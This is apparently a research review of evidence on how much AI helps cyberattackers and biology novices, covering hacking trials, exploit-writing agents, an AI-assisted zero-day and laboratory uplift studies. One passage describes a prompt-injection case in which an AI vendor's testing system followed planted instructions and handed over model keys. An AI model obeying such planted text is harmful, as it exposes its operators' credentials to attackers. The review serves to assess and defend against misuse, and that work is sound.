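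The evidence conflicts on whether AI helps less-skilled or more-skilled people more. In the RAND trial, novices seemed to gain more than technical participants, and Che and colleagues found that weaker novices gained more than stronger ones. Hacking competitions suggest the opposite. IT Brief New Zealand's *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (2026) describes a contest run by the training company Hack The Box, with 120 teams using AI agents and 958 without. Agent use was associated with large productivity gains among experienced teams and weaker results among less-skilled ones. At another of the company's competitions in 2026, 17 of the top 25 teams used agents, according to Help Net Security's *The best human hacking team still out-solved the best AI team*.

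The competition teams chose whether to use agents, and the strongest teams may simply have been the quickest to adopt them. Task difficulty could also explain some of the disagreement. On easy tasks, experts have little room to improve, so novices get most of the gain. On hard tasks, a novice may be unable to direct an agent or notice when it is wrong. GTG-1002's operators had to do both.

Skill also seems only weakly related to risk among the banned accounts. Guru and colleagues found a correlation of 0.28 between a user's technical sophistication and the rest of the risk score, so sophistication accounts for about 8% of the variation. But Claude graded sophistication from the users' prompts and tool use, and AI assistance might make a beginner look more expert than they are.

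### Easy targets and striking cases

Trial participants had to attack the targets they were given, while criminals can look for weak ones. Suppose an attack works against one organisation in a hundred. An experiment with a single fixed target would almost always record a failure, but a criminal who tried a thousand organisations would breach about ten. AI makes this strategy more attractive because it reduces the effort each attempt takes. One financially motivated group in Anthropic's 2026 report found a method that worked and then tried it on about 30 AI companies in roughly four days.

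Choosing easy targets probably explains much of what the ShinyHunters affiliates achieved, since they searched 1.8 million apps for exposed passwords and keys. It explains less about spies, who want information from particular organisations, though they can still choose the easiest way in. GTG-20006, for example, reached some of its targets through companies that run hotel Wi-Fi. To separate the effect of target choice from other causes, analysts would need to know how many targets each attacker tried and failed to break into. GTG-1002 is one of the few cases with even an approximate figure.

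The last difference is that companies select striking cases for publication. Anthropic states that the operations in its September 2026 report "aren't typical misuse". A trial estimates the average effect on all participants, including those AI doesn't help. If AI turned one person in a hundred into a capable intruder, the trial's AI group of about 78 people would have a 46% chance of including no such person. Even if it included one, the average would hardly change. The trial's estimate can therefore be accurate for typical users even if Anthropic is right that a few attackers have gained a great deal.

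Selection certainly explains part of the disagreement, and the age of the models does not explain GTG-1002. The existing data can't separate the effects of agents, skill and free choice of targets, because the successful attackers usually had at least two of these advantages.

### Attack frameworks that others have built

Incalmo depends on scaffolding, about 8,000 lines of specialised code that most criminals could not write. But once someone publishes such a framework, others can skip that work. GTG-1002 built its own in 2025. Less than a year later, Anthropic found that every class of attacker it investigated had adopted the same way of working, and that publicly available frameworks such as PentAGI reproduced much of the scaffolding.

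Google's *ARTEX and Friends*, published on 30 October 2026, advised defenders on responding to "machine-speed intrusions" by attackers using ARTEX and similar frameworks. These are tools for penetration testing (breaking into a network with its owner's permission). Singer and colleagues have published Incalmo's code too. They argue that such security tools have historically helped defenders more than attackers, and they told leading AI companies about their results so that the companies could watch for misuse.

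The expertise needed to build a prototype is a barrier to novices only until somebody shares the code. After that, a novice needs only to install and run it. Sperisen and colleagues note that even installing Claude Code may put off some non-technical users, but chatbots can help them with that. The RAND trial gave its participants plain chatbots, so it could not measure what a novice would achieve with a ready-made attack framework. A future trial could include such a framework on an isolated network.

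Public frameworks may also make some attackers easier to catch, because defenders can study the code in advance and attackers who run the same software may leave similar traces.

### Turning the victim's AI against it

Attackers can also benefit from their victims' AI. The group that attacked about 30 AI companies had earlier planted instructions in an AI vendor's automated testing system. The system followed them and handed over its credentials, including keys to several providers' models. The group used the stolen keys to keep attacking the vendor and other targets. It was trying to gain access to an unreleased Claude model but never did.

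The ShinyHunters affiliates stole AI keys during several intrusions and used one for about three weeks to attack other organisations, including a French retail chain that they compromised. In another case, a lone French-speaking hacktivist ran a month-long campaign against European political organisations entirely on stolen keys. Anthropic points out that stolen keys can be resold, shift the computing bill to someone else, and make the attacker's activity look like a legitimate customer's.

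Prototypes usually miss these advantages. Researchers pay for their own model, so their costs are higher than a thief's would be, although at $15 an attack the saving is small. The cover is probably more valuable, because an AI company may have to work out that someone other than the paying customer is using the key before it bans the account.

Singer and colleagues also don't mention any AI tools on their simulated networks. A company's AI assistant may have access to its files, passwords and other software, so an attacker who can mislead it may be able to skip several steps of lateral movement. Controlled trials can miss this too, because they compare attackers who have AI with attackers who don't, and an attacker without AI could still exploit the victim's. Researchers could measure the effect by adding an AI assistant to one of two otherwise identical networks and comparing how far the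 same attackers get in each.

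## Software flaws: exploit-writing agents and the first AI-built zero-day

Many of the intruders in the previous section got in with stolen passwords or through flaws that were already public. Writing a new exploit has usually taken specialist skill. If AI can supply that skill, attackers could break into systems they couldn't before.

A known flaw is one that somebody has reported, normally to the software's maker, who then releases a patch. Most known flaws are listed in CVE, a public catalogue, with a number and a short description. Attackers can still use a known flaw against anyone who hasn't installed the patch. A zero-day is a flaw that the maker doesn't yet know about, so no patch exists.

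Anthropic's Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) argue in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* that known flaws are in some ways more dangerous than zero-days. The patch shows attackers where the flaw is, so they only have to write an exploit before people update.

### GPT-4 and 15 known flaws

In *LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities*, Fang, Bindu and colleagues (2024) tested whether an agent could exploit known flaws without human help. They collected 15 flaws in open-source software, including WordPress plugins and Python packages. Their agent needed only 91 lines of code, which connected GPT-4 to a web browser, a search engine, a terminal and tools for writing and running programs. The agent had five attempts at each flaw, on isolated copies of the software.

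When given the public description of each flaw, the GPT-4 agent exploited 13 of the 15 (87%) at least once. Only 40% of individual attempts succeeded, which is more relevant to an attacker who may get one try before the target notices. GPT-3.5 and eight open models exploited none of the flaws. Without the descriptions, GPT-4 correctly identified five flaws but exploited only one (7%).

An attempt cost $3.52 on average, which works out to $8.80 per success. Fang and colleagues estimated that a human expert would cost $25 per flaw, assuming half an hour's work at $50 an hour. They also tried two open-source security scanners, which exploited none of the flaws. The scanners are a weak baseline for uplift because they can't exploit flaws by themselves, and the researchers couldn't run them on several of the 15 flaws.

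### Public exploits the agent could have copied

Later that month, the security researcher Chris Rohlf proposed a better baseline, an attacker with a search engine. In *No, LLM Agents can not Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities* (2024), Rohlf found public exploits for 11 of the flaws, most of them only a few lines long. The official US vulnerability database linked to them, and the agent had web search, so it may have adapted other people's exploits rather than written its own. If so, an attacker could have done the same with a search engine, and AI mostly saved effort.

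Fang and colleagues point out that 11 of the 15 flaws became public after GPT-4's training data ended, and that the agent exploited nine of those. This makes it unlikely that GPT-4 remembered the answers, but the agent could still have looked them up. The drop from 87% to 7% when the description was removed doesn't show whether it did, because an agent without the description also doesn't know what to search for. Leaving the description in place and turning off web search would have been a better test. Rohlf tried this by hand with one flaw, and GPT-4 failed because the description omitted a detail that the public exploits included. Nobody else could check what the agent had done, because the researchers did not release its code or output.

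Rohlf also objected to the choice of flaws. Fang and colleagues had dropped any flaw they could not reproduce, which probably left them with the simpler ones. Thousands of flaws become public every year, and a test on 15 easily reproduced ones isn't enough to estimate what share of the rest an agent could exploit.

Schneier's *Using LLMs to Exploit Vulnerabilities* quotes the abstract of a follow-up paper in which teams of agents exploited "zero-days," which the paper defines as flaws unknown to the agent beforehand. This definition is looser than the usual one because it can include flaws that are already public.

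### What newer models can do

A true zero-day has no public exploit for an agent to copy. Carlini and colleagues tested Claude Mythos Preview on zero-days partly because it could not have seen the answers in training. They gave the model a program and its source code on a machine with no internet connection, and asked it to find a flaw. It found and exploited zero-days in every major operating system and every major web browser. One was a 17-year-old flaw in the operating system FreeBSD that let an attacker take complete control of a server over the internet. Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked the model for exploits overnight and had a complete, working one by morning.

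The improvement was sudden. Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released earlier in 2026, turned a set of Firefox flaws into working exploits twice in several hundred attempts. When the researchers repeated the experiment with Mythos Preview, it succeeded 181 times.

It scanned the Linux kernel (the core of the operating system) several thousand times and found flaws that an attacker could trigger remotely, but it could not exploit any of them. It did better with known Linux flaws that let someone with limited access to a machine gain full control. From a list of 100, it selected 40 that looked exploitable and exploited more than half of those 40. That is at least 21 of the original 100, so the success rate depends heavily on who picks the flaws.

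Finding zero-days also costs far more than $8.80. The run that found a 27-year-old flaw in the operating system OpenBSD cost less than $50, but nobody knew in advance which run would succeed. The whole search took a thousand runs and cost just under $20,000, though it produced several dozen other findings.

Benchmarks with fixed sets of known flaws give a more systematic picture. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) describes two that academics had recently built. On the first, Mythos Preview achieved the highest level of control in 21 of 41 flaws in the part of Chrome that runs websites' code. On the second, which is broader, it exploited 157 of 898 flaws (17%) within two hours, compared with 15 for Opus 4.6. The *ExploitGym* paper, which introduced the larger benchmark, reports 120 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

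These percentages are lower than the 87% from 2024 because the tasks are much harder. Many earlier benchmarks required only a proof of concept, which shows that a flaw is real but may not give an attacker anything useful. The 898-flaw test required the model to run its own code on the target, but the researchers switched off some common defences for the main runs. They also disabled the models' safeguards, so a criminal using the same models through an ordinary account might get less help.

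People have since built exploits and found serious flaws with models that anyone can use. According to The Hacker News' *Researchers Used a Public OpenAI Model* (2026), the security company XBOW took six days to build an exploit that combined three flaws in Chrome and could run code on Windows. XBOW's staff are specialists, but Otto (2026) is a reporter with no coding experience. *I've never hunted for a software vulnerability before* describes how Otto used two free models to find, in six hours, a critical flaw in a WordPress plugin that runs on more than 40,000 sites. This shows that a person no longer needs to be able to program to find a serious flaw, though we can't tell from one success how often other beginners would fail.

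### How many exploits lead to attacks

An exploit does harm only when someone uses it, and for most published flaws, investigators never see an attack. Jacobs, Romanosky and colleagues (2019), in *Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS)*, examined 25,159 flaws published between mid-2016 and mid-2018. Investigators saw attackers use 3.7% of them within a year. The rate was much higher for flaws with public exploit code, but Householder, Spring and colleagues (2020) found that only 4.1% of flaws in the CVE catalogue had such code within a year.

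*Improving vulnerability remediation through better exploit prediction* (Jacobs, Romanosky and colleagues, 2020) covered a longer period and about 76,000 flaws. About 9,700 had public exploit code and 4,200 had been attacked, but only 2,100 were in both groups. Most flaws with public exploit code had no known attack, and half of the attacked flaws had no public exploit.

For current figures, Garrity (2026), in *State of Exploitation 1H-2026*, uses records from VulnCheck, a company that tracks attacks on software flaws.

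| Flaws | Share that attackers used |
|---|---|
| All, published 2016–2018 | 3.7% within a year |
| With published proof-of-concept code, 2016–2018 | 16.5% within a year |
| With code in a ready-made hacking toolkit, 2016–2018 | 37.1% within a year |
| All, published 2009–2018 | 5.5% |
| With public exploit code, 2009–2018 | About 22% |
| First half of 2026 (newly attacked flaws divided by newly published ones) | 1.4% |
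| Discovered with AI's help | 1.3% so far |

Suppose an agent as successful as the one in the 2024 experiment tries to exploit 100 newly published flaws, and somebody publishes the 87 working exploits it produces. At the 2016–2018 rate for flaws with published code, attackers would use about 14 of those exploits within a year. They used about 2.4% of flaws without such code, so they would have attacked about two of the 87 flaws anyway. Publishing the exploits would therefore add about 12 attacked flaws, and about 73 exploits would go unused for at least a year.

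Even 12 may be too many, because people tend to write exploits for flaws that are worth attacking, such as those in popular software, whereas the agent in this example writes one for every flaw it can. On the other hand, a criminal who builds an exploit privately probably intends to use it, so the rate for published code would be too low for private exploits. A criminal can also use one exploit against thousands of organisations, so the number of attacked flaws doesn't show how many victims there are.

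The old rates may no longer apply now that AI has made exploit code easier to produce. VulnCheck (2026) found public exploits for 10,480 of the flaws catalogued in 2025, and attributed much of that year's growth to AI-generated code, some of which did not work. It also recorded attacks on about 420 flaws from 2025. Even if all of those had public exploits, only 4% of the flaws with exploit code had been attacked, compared with 16.5% in the older data. This is partly because many of the 2025 flaws had been public for only a few months. But if AI produces many exploits that don't work or that nobody wants, the existence of an exploit becomes a weaker sign that an attack will follow.

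Garrity found that attackers had used only 14 of 1,061 flaws discovered with AI's help. That low count is reassuring about the flaws that researchers find and report, but it can't measure how much AI helps criminals, because a criminal who finds a zero-day with AI has no reason to report it or credit the model.

### A criminal zero-day probably built with AI

In May 2026, Google reported the first case in which it believed a threat actor had used AI to develop a zero-day exploit. Prominent cybercriminals were planning together to attack many targets. Their exploit was a script that bypassed two-factor authentication (the second check after a password) in a popular open-source tool for managing computer systems through a web browser.

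Google had "high confidence" that AI had helped both to find the flaw and to write the exploit, though it did not think the criminals had used Gemini. The script had many tutorial-style explanatory notes, detailed help menus, and a severity score that the model had apparently made up. These features are good evidence that AI wrote the script but weaker evidence that AI found the flaw, because a person could have found it and then asked a model to write the code.

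The type of flaw provides some further evidence that AI helped discover it. The tool's developer had included an exception that contradicted the two-factor check. Conventional scanners look for crashes and unsafe handling of data, so they tend to miss flaws like this, where the program runs normally but its rules are wrong. Language models are better at noticing them because they can compare what the code does with what its developer seems to have intended. Human experts can find such flaws too, so this makes AI's role plausible but doesn't prove it.

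Google reported the flaw to the tool's maker, which released a patch, and Google thinks this may have prevented the attack. According to SiliconANGLE's *Google says criminals used AI to build a working zero-day exploit* (2026), errors in the criminals' implementation probably also interfered with the exploit's use. A more basic limitation was that the exploit required a valid username and password. The planned mass attack would have needed working credentials for each target, so the supply of stolen passwords could still have limited the attack however good the exploit was.

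The case confirms that criminals are willing to build zero-day exploits with AI, but nobody has reported a victim. John Hultquist, the chief analyst at Google's threat intelligence group, told SiliconANGLE that for each zero-day exploit investigators can trace to AI, there are "probably many more". This is plausible because investigators linked this one to AI largely through features of the script that another model or a more careful criminal might have left out.

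Google's report also describes a less dramatic use of AI that may matter as much. The North Korean group APT45 sent a model thousands of repetitive prompts to analyse known flaws and check exploits for them. Google judged that building such a large collection of exploits would be impractical without AI. APT45 already had skilled hackers, so the uplift was mainly in scale.

### From the 2024 prototype to real attacks

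Fang and colleagues published their work in April 2024. How long attackers took to match it depends on what we count as equivalent.

| Real case | Flaws | What AI did | Months after the prototype |
|---|---|---|---|
| GTG-1002, detected September 2025 | Included one in a public web server | Found and exploited flaws while people approved the main steps | 17 |
| Criminal exploit, reported May 2026 | Zero-day | Probably helped to find the flaw and write the exploit, with no known victims | 25 |
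| Breach of DIVD, reported October 2026 | Two zero-days | Gained full control in seconds, then stole data | 30 |
| Attack framework, reported November 2026 | Known, already patched | Wrote exploits and launched them with no human involved | 31 |

*AI Agent Chains Zammad Zero-Days To Take Over DIVD Systems in Seconds* (Paganini, 2026) describes how an agent used two flaws in the helpdesk software of DIVD, a Dutch organisation that reports flaws to the people affected by them. The attack was remarkably fast, but its speed doesn't show whether AI or a person had discovered the flaws.

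The November framework is the closest match to the 2024 prototype. *Google Says AI Agents Now Turn Patches Into Working Exploits* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Google's researchers found the framework on a server the attackers had left exposed. It monitored popular web applications for security updates, worked out what each update had fixed, wrote an exploit and launched it automatically. *AI Framework Autonomously Weaponized Flaws in Real Attacks, Google Says* (Arghire, 2026) reports that attackers used the framework in real attacks. The framework went further than the prototype, which started with a description of the flaw somebody else had written and attacked only the researchers' own copies of the software.

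The lag was therefore about a year and a half for supervised agents and about two and a half years for agents working alone. Both figures are upper limits, because investigators may have missed earlier attackers.

Fang and colleagues probably overestimated what GPT-4 added in 2024, because attackers could already copy public exploits for most of the flaws. An executive at the security company CyberProof told ITPro at the time that criminals' growing interest in ChatGPT had not yet produced more effective attacks (*AI's use as a hacking tool has been overhyped*). But the result was also a useful early warning. Two years later, Mythos Preview could find flaws without a description, which had been the hardest task for GPT-4. Rohlf's criticism of the evidence still looks sound, but it was explicitly about the models of the time, and anyone who took it as a forecast would have been badly prepared.

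The prototype was less useful for estimating harm. Garrity counted about 200 flaws in the first half of 2026 that attackers used within a month of publication, almost the same number as in the first halves of 2024 and 2025, although the number of published flaws had risen by 45% in six months. Garrity concludes that AI's impact has been "real but modest". Google went further in September, concluding in *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) that AI was measurably changing the pace of exploitation. Both may be right, since Garrity's data end in June, before the two most autonomous cases in the table became known.

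If AI is helping attackers, the effect should appear first in how quickly they act. The median time from a flaw's publication to the first evidence of an attack fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 in the first half of 2026. This is consistent with AI speeding up exploit writing, but a surge in new flaws could also lower the median, because more of the attacked flaws would be recent. In October, defenders had to race to patch an AI-discovered flaw in PHP, a programming language many websites use. *The AI-Discovered Bug That Could Have Become a Cybersecurity Disaster* (Booth, 2026) reports that attempted attacks surged as details leaked.

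How much an attacker gains from speed depends on how fast the victim patches. Jacobs and colleagues cite an older analysis of almost 300 companies, in which the median time to fix a flaw was 100 days. If AI cut the time needed to write an exploit from three weeks to one day, an attacker would have 99 days instead of 79 to use it against a company that takes 100 days to patch, an increase of a quarter. Against a company that patches in 22 days, the attacker would have 21 days instead of one.

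## Biology and novices: from classroom exercises to laboratory trials

Attackers in the cyber cases could run a program, see it fail and try again within minutes. A person making a virus has to carry out each step by hand, often over several days, and may not learn until much later that an early step went wrong. Even a perfect explanation from a chatbot might therefore not enable its user to do the work. Most studies of this problem have used novices, though some researchers object that trained scientists are more important to test.

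### The 2023 classroom exercise

*Can large language models democratize access to dual-use biotechnology?* (Soice, Rocha and colleagues, 2023) describes an MIT exercise in which the prototype was a conversation with chatbots. Three groups of three or four people without scientific training spent an hour asking GPT-4 and other chatbots how someone might cause a pandemic. The chatbots named four potential pandemic pathogens, explained in outline how scientists make viruses, pointed to published protocols, and suggested ways for people without laboratory skills to get the work done. Soice and colleagues concluded that once scientists have convincingly identified a virus that could cause a pandemic, language models will make it accessible to many people, including some who have hardly worked in a laboratory.

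The exercise did not test that conclusion, because nobody did laboratory work and no group was limited to search engines. Participants could search the web on their own devices, so some of what they found may not have come from the chatbots. They had already heard experts discuss biological risks in class, which probably helped them ask good questions. The chatbots overlooked an important obstacle for one of the pathogens, and a novice would have had no reason to notice the omission.

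Soice and colleagues acknowledge most of this. They call the study a qualitative classroom exercise, not a rigorous set of experiments, and concede that chatbots could not yet guide a non-expert through reliably causing a pandemic. They attribute this mainly to how little scientists know about which pathogens could cause one, rather than to the chatbots' limitations.

The groups had no time to ask for help with a protocol, but Soice and colleagues thought there was little need because the published instructions were so detailed. This argument weakens the case for uplift. If it is right, a person who found the same instructions with a search engine could follow them too, and the chatbot would mostly save searching time. Otherwise, the hard part is the laboratory work, which the exercise left out.

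### The first comparisons with the internet

Two larger studies followed in 2024. Mouton, Lucas and Guest published a RAND red-team study, *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, and OpenAI published *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation*. Both covered planning and finding information rather than laboratory work.

The controlled studies that followed the early warnings gave limited evidence, Chan and colleagues conclude, that general-purpose models added much to what people could already do with the internet. But neither of the 2024 studies measured whether AI could help someone carry out an experiment, and a good plan doesn't guarantee that the experiment will work.

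### Eight weeks in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger trial that tested this in the summer of 2025. The researchers recruited 153 people around Boston, none of whom had more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. Most were undergraduates, and half came from biology-related fields, so many knew some of the theory.

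The researchers randomly gave 77 participants access to the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI as well as the internet, and gave the other 76 the internet alone. Everyone could attend 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. The five tasks stood in for the work of making a virus from a known genetic sequence, but used no dangerous pathogens. Participants received goals without instructions, so they had to work out a method and choose materials from a stock list that included irrelevant items. The staff who assessed the results did not know which group a sample came from.

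| Task | Internet only | AI and internet |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes of liquid accurately | 78% | 82% |
| Growing cells | 55% | 69% |
| Assembling DNA | 18% | 16% |
| Producing a harmless virus | 12% | 18% |
| Measuring an amount of genetic material | 7% | 10% |
| All three core tasks (cells, DNA and virus) | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The main measure was completion of all three core tasks, which five people managed with the internet alone and four with AI. A difference of one person could easily be chance, so this isn't evidence that AI made people worse at the tasks. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about 10 percentage points worse with AI to 7 points better.

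AI helped most clearly with growing cells. The AI group succeeded about six days earlier on average and needed fewer attempts. It also had a higher success rate, but the difference narrowly missed statistical significance among all participants (P = 0.059). The difference was significant among the 128 who attended at least 35 sessions (80% against 63%). Hong and colleagues did not adjust for testing several tasks, so one result near the threshold is weak evidence by itself.

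The researchers also combined all five tasks in a statistical model that they chose after seeing the data. It estimated that AI would make a novice 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. It also estimated that AI increased completion of the core tasks by about a third, even though fewer people in the AI group had completed them. This estimate differs from the raw count because the model uses evidence from every task, including those where the AI group did better. This is a reasonable way to use scarce data, but it assumes that AI's effects on the tasks are related.

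In another exploratory analysis, Hong and colleagues divided four of the tasks into 22 steps. A larger share of the AI group completed each step except the last step of assembling DNA. The researchers estimated an 81% to 96% probability, depending on the task, that AI helped people get further. This resembles the hacking trials, in which novices with AI made more progress but seldom completed an attack. Getting further may matter more over a longer period, since someone who has reached a late step has less left to learn.

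Experts had expected a much larger effect. In a companion survey, which the Forecasting Research Institute discusses in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?*, specialists and people with strong forecasting records predicted that 12% of the internet group and 27% of the AI group would complete the core tasks. They overestimated both how much AI would help and how well novices could follow published instructions without it.

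The trial also made some things easier than they would be for an attacker. Participants worked in a fully equipped laboratory with materials already in stock, and did the tasks separately instead of using the product of one in the next. But they had to work alone and couldn't ask another person for advice or study outside the sessions, both of which a real attacker could do.

### A pilot with ten people

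An earlier, much smaller laboratory study had a more striking result. In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025) asked ten employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory, none with laboratory experience, to make bacteria produce a harmless protein. The work took three days. Five could use OpenAI's o1 and the internet, and the other five could use only the internet. Three of the five with o1 succeeded on the first attempt, compared with one of the five without it.

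Even if AI made no difference and the same four people would have succeeded anyway, random assignment would have put at least three of them in the AI group about 26% of the time. A biologist also helped people who got stuck, which makes the later results harder to interpret. The study reports four successes with AI and three without after two attempts, but its descriptions of the individual attempts account for only two successes without AI.

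Romero-Severson and colleagues present the study as a pilot, and its observations are more useful than its success rates. They first tried a version of ChatGPT with vision and voice, expecting novices to prefer it. Users found it distracting, and it often told them to press a red button that the equipment didn't have. The final version, with o1, avoided this problem, but its long answers slowed people down. A written test of biological knowledge would probably have missed both problems.

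The researchers argue that such studies should focus on how AI helps rather than on statistical significance, because people and circumstances vary too much. Close observation can explain a result, but without a large enough comparison, the apparent effect may not be real.

### Large gains on computer tasks

Novices gained much more from AI when they worked only on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 people problems from eight sets of biology tests, allowing up to 13 hours for the longest. Some participants could consult several mid-2025 models, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4, while the others had only the internet.

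AI raised accuracy from about 5% to just over 17%, which is a large gain, to about 3.4 times the original level. Zhang and colleagues describe this as 4.16 times more accurate, and Chan and colleagues repeat the figure, but 4.16 is an odds ratio. Odds compare the chance of being right with the chance of being wrong, so they rise faster than accuracy.

On a test of practical virology problems, novices scored 28% with AI and 5% without it, while experts without AI scored 22%. Novices with AI also beat experts on two of the three other tests that compared them with experts. These results don't show that AI made the novices better virologists, because the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question and a novice can submit a model's correct answer without understanding it.

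The experiment was only partly randomised. Ten people without a scientific or technical background switched between working with and without AI over two months, and chose tasks from a list that gave priority to the least-completed tests. The researchers randomly assigned the other 47, who could program, to work with or without AI, usually for a single task. The evidence on the written tests therefore comes from very few people, though each answered many questions.

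AI gave no benefit on a long virology design task, where participants scored 53% with it and 58% without. Zhang and colleagues think AI didn't help because they had given everyone the key scientific paper, so nobody had to find it. If so, part of AI's advantage on other tasks may come from finding the right information, which is also most of what the chatbots did in the 2023 classroom exercise. The result is uncertain because the researchers accidentally left out part of the task's instructions and some models refused to help.

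### Why success on a computer did not carry over

The two 2026 studies used many of the same models, so the age of the models can't explain why their results differ. Safeguards are not a good explanation either. Hong and colleagues used models without the safety filters that normally block dangerous biology questions, so if anything their participants should have received more help.

Low statistical power explains only part of the difference. Hong and colleagues planned for completion rates of 19% without AI and 40% with it. Because so few people finished, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds, which would have raised completion from 6.6% to about 12%. But if AI had raised the odds as much as it did on the computer tasks, about 17 people in the AI group would have finished instead of four, a result well outside the trial's confidence interval.

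Comparing ratios exaggerates the difference between AI's effect on growing cells and its effect on the computer tasks. AI raised success at growing cells by about 14 percentage points, slightly more than its 12-point gain on the computer tasks. The ratios differ so much because over half of the internet group succeeded at growing cells without AI, while novices without AI got almost none of the computer questions right.

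A more basic difference is that a test gives credit for each correct answer, while producing a virus requires every step to work. In the laboratory trial, 11 more people succeeded at growing cells with AI than without, but only 12 people in the AI group assembled the DNA, compared with 14 in the internet group. Nobody could complete the core tasks without assembling the DNA, so help with growing cells could not make up for failing at that step.

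Many people have assumed that the bottleneck was hands-on skill, which is part of what researchers call tacit knowledge, the kind people learn by doing and find hard to write down. Some of the trial's evidence supports this explanation. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because a video can show how to hold an instrument or what healthy cells look like.

Much of the trouble with assembling DNA came before the lab work began. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, reanalysed the AI group's conversations and notebooks for RAND and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation. Participants first had to work out on a computer which of the supplied pieces of DNA to use and how to join them. The original analysis counted 56 of the 60 who requested materials as having chosen correctly, but many of them had requested both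 right and wrong pieces and then used the wrong ones. In their last attempts, only 29 people used the right pieces and a method that could work.

Of the 29 people who started with a correct plan, 12 (41%) assembled the DNA. If the other 31 had also started with a correct plan and succeeded at the same rate, about 25 of the 60 would have assembled it, compared with 14 in the internet group. That estimate is probably too high, because people who planned correctly may also have been better at the laboratory work. Hands-on skill was still a serious obstacle, since 17 of the 29 failed even with a workable plan.

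The reanalysis makes the gap between the two studies more surprising, since choosing DNA is computer work, which AI was supposed to help with. It suggests that either the models were less reliable on this problem than their test scores implied or novices didn't give them enough information. A future trial could separate bad advice from poor technique by giving some participants in each group a correct plan for a harmless task and seeing how many could carry it out.

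Uplift also depends on how people use AI. On one of the computer tests, novices using AI scored 25%, while the best model alone scored 49%, so the novices would have done better by handing in the model's answers. Zhang and colleagues found that people who deferred more to the models tended to score higher. In the laboratory, however, following wrong advice could waste days of work, and novices often lacked the knowledge to tell when the advice was wrong.

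Hong and colleagues gave everyone four hours of training in using AI, but 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image, even though a picture of a failed experiment might have helped a model find the problem. It isn't clear that using AI more would have helped, because neither the amount of AI use nor the number of images uploaded predicted who succeeded at growing cells. But people who are struggling may ask AI for more help, which could hide any benefit of using it.

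Between the second and eighth weeks of the trial, participants with AI became less confident that it was helping, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped them. A survey of people who have not tried AI for a task may therefore overestimate how useful it would be.

### How long hands-on skills take to learn

A lack of hands-on skill can hold novices back without stopping them permanently. In *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026), also writing for SecureBio, argue that people lump together skills that differ greatly in difficulty. They estimate how long each takes to learn: days for basic manual techniques with supervision, or weeks without it; weeks to months for running a whole procedure without missing steps, or for recognising common failures; and years for diagnosing unfamiliar failures. They argue that misuse may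 depend mostly on the easier skills, so inexperience gives society less protection than many people think.

These times are estimated from the writers' laboratory experience, but the trial gives them some support. Growing cells was supposed to be hard for people without a mentor, but more than half of the internet group managed it. The low completion rate for the core tasks supports the opposite view, that combining several basic skills is much harder than learning one.

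Jia and colleagues also note that many thousands of people, including high-school students, learn laboratory work every year. Most of them have teachers, but the trial's participants did not. The 39 sessions totaled 156 hours, or about four weeks of full-time work, near the bottom of the range Jia and colleagues give for learning to run a procedure. More time would probably have helped both groups. If AI mainly speeds up learning, the gap between the groups could widen for a while and then close as the internet group caught up.

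### Newer models and better-trained users

Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst that leading AI could do. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that had misled participants, and cope better with badly written questions. They expect that future trials could find more uplift. Their argument is strong for the step of choosing DNA, where bad advice clearly hurt participants' performance. It is weaker for steps that depend on technique, because correcting the advice would not improve participants' manual skill.

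Other evidence suggests that the result may be out of date. In *The shelf life of LLM findings*, Queen and Zou (2026) retested 50 widely cited findings about language models on newer models. By September 2026, 44% had largely disappeared and another 34% had become much weaker. Most of those that disappeared described mistakes that newer models no longer make, and the wrong advice in the laboratory trial was a similar kind of mistake. But these were tests of models, and a finding about what people can do in a laboratory may last longer.

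Biology tests give only a rough idea of how much AI capabilities have changed. Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026) found in *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* that many test questions are no longer informative, and that recent gains are concentrated in the difficult questions thought to matter most for real risks. However, SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes OpenAI's latest leading model as highly capable in biology, with mixed changes from earlier models rather than a distinct jump.

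Many of these tests also leave out the messiness of laboratory work. In *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*, OpenAI says that tests built around charts and images from scientific papers may miss the ambiguous pictures and conflicting observations scientists deal with every day. Its new set of 100 tasks uses raw experimental data instead. A model that does well on these tasks should be better at explaining why a novice's experiment failed, if the novice shows it the right evidence.

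Repeating the laboratory trial with current models would be the surest way to find out. METR proposes running such trials about twice a year to check the results of quicker tests. The 2025 trial cost $1.9 million, and four people worked on it for more than a year. Four new leading models came out while it was running. METR considers a shortage of skilled staff a bigger obstacle than money, and says adding another model is straightforward once a trial has its participants.

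A repeat could also give participants more practice with AI beforehand. METR suggests that the 2025 trial may have underestimated what AI can do because many participants were slow to learn how to use it. That is plausible, but more training would change what the trial measures, from the gain for a typical novice to something closer to what a determined novice could gain after months of practice.

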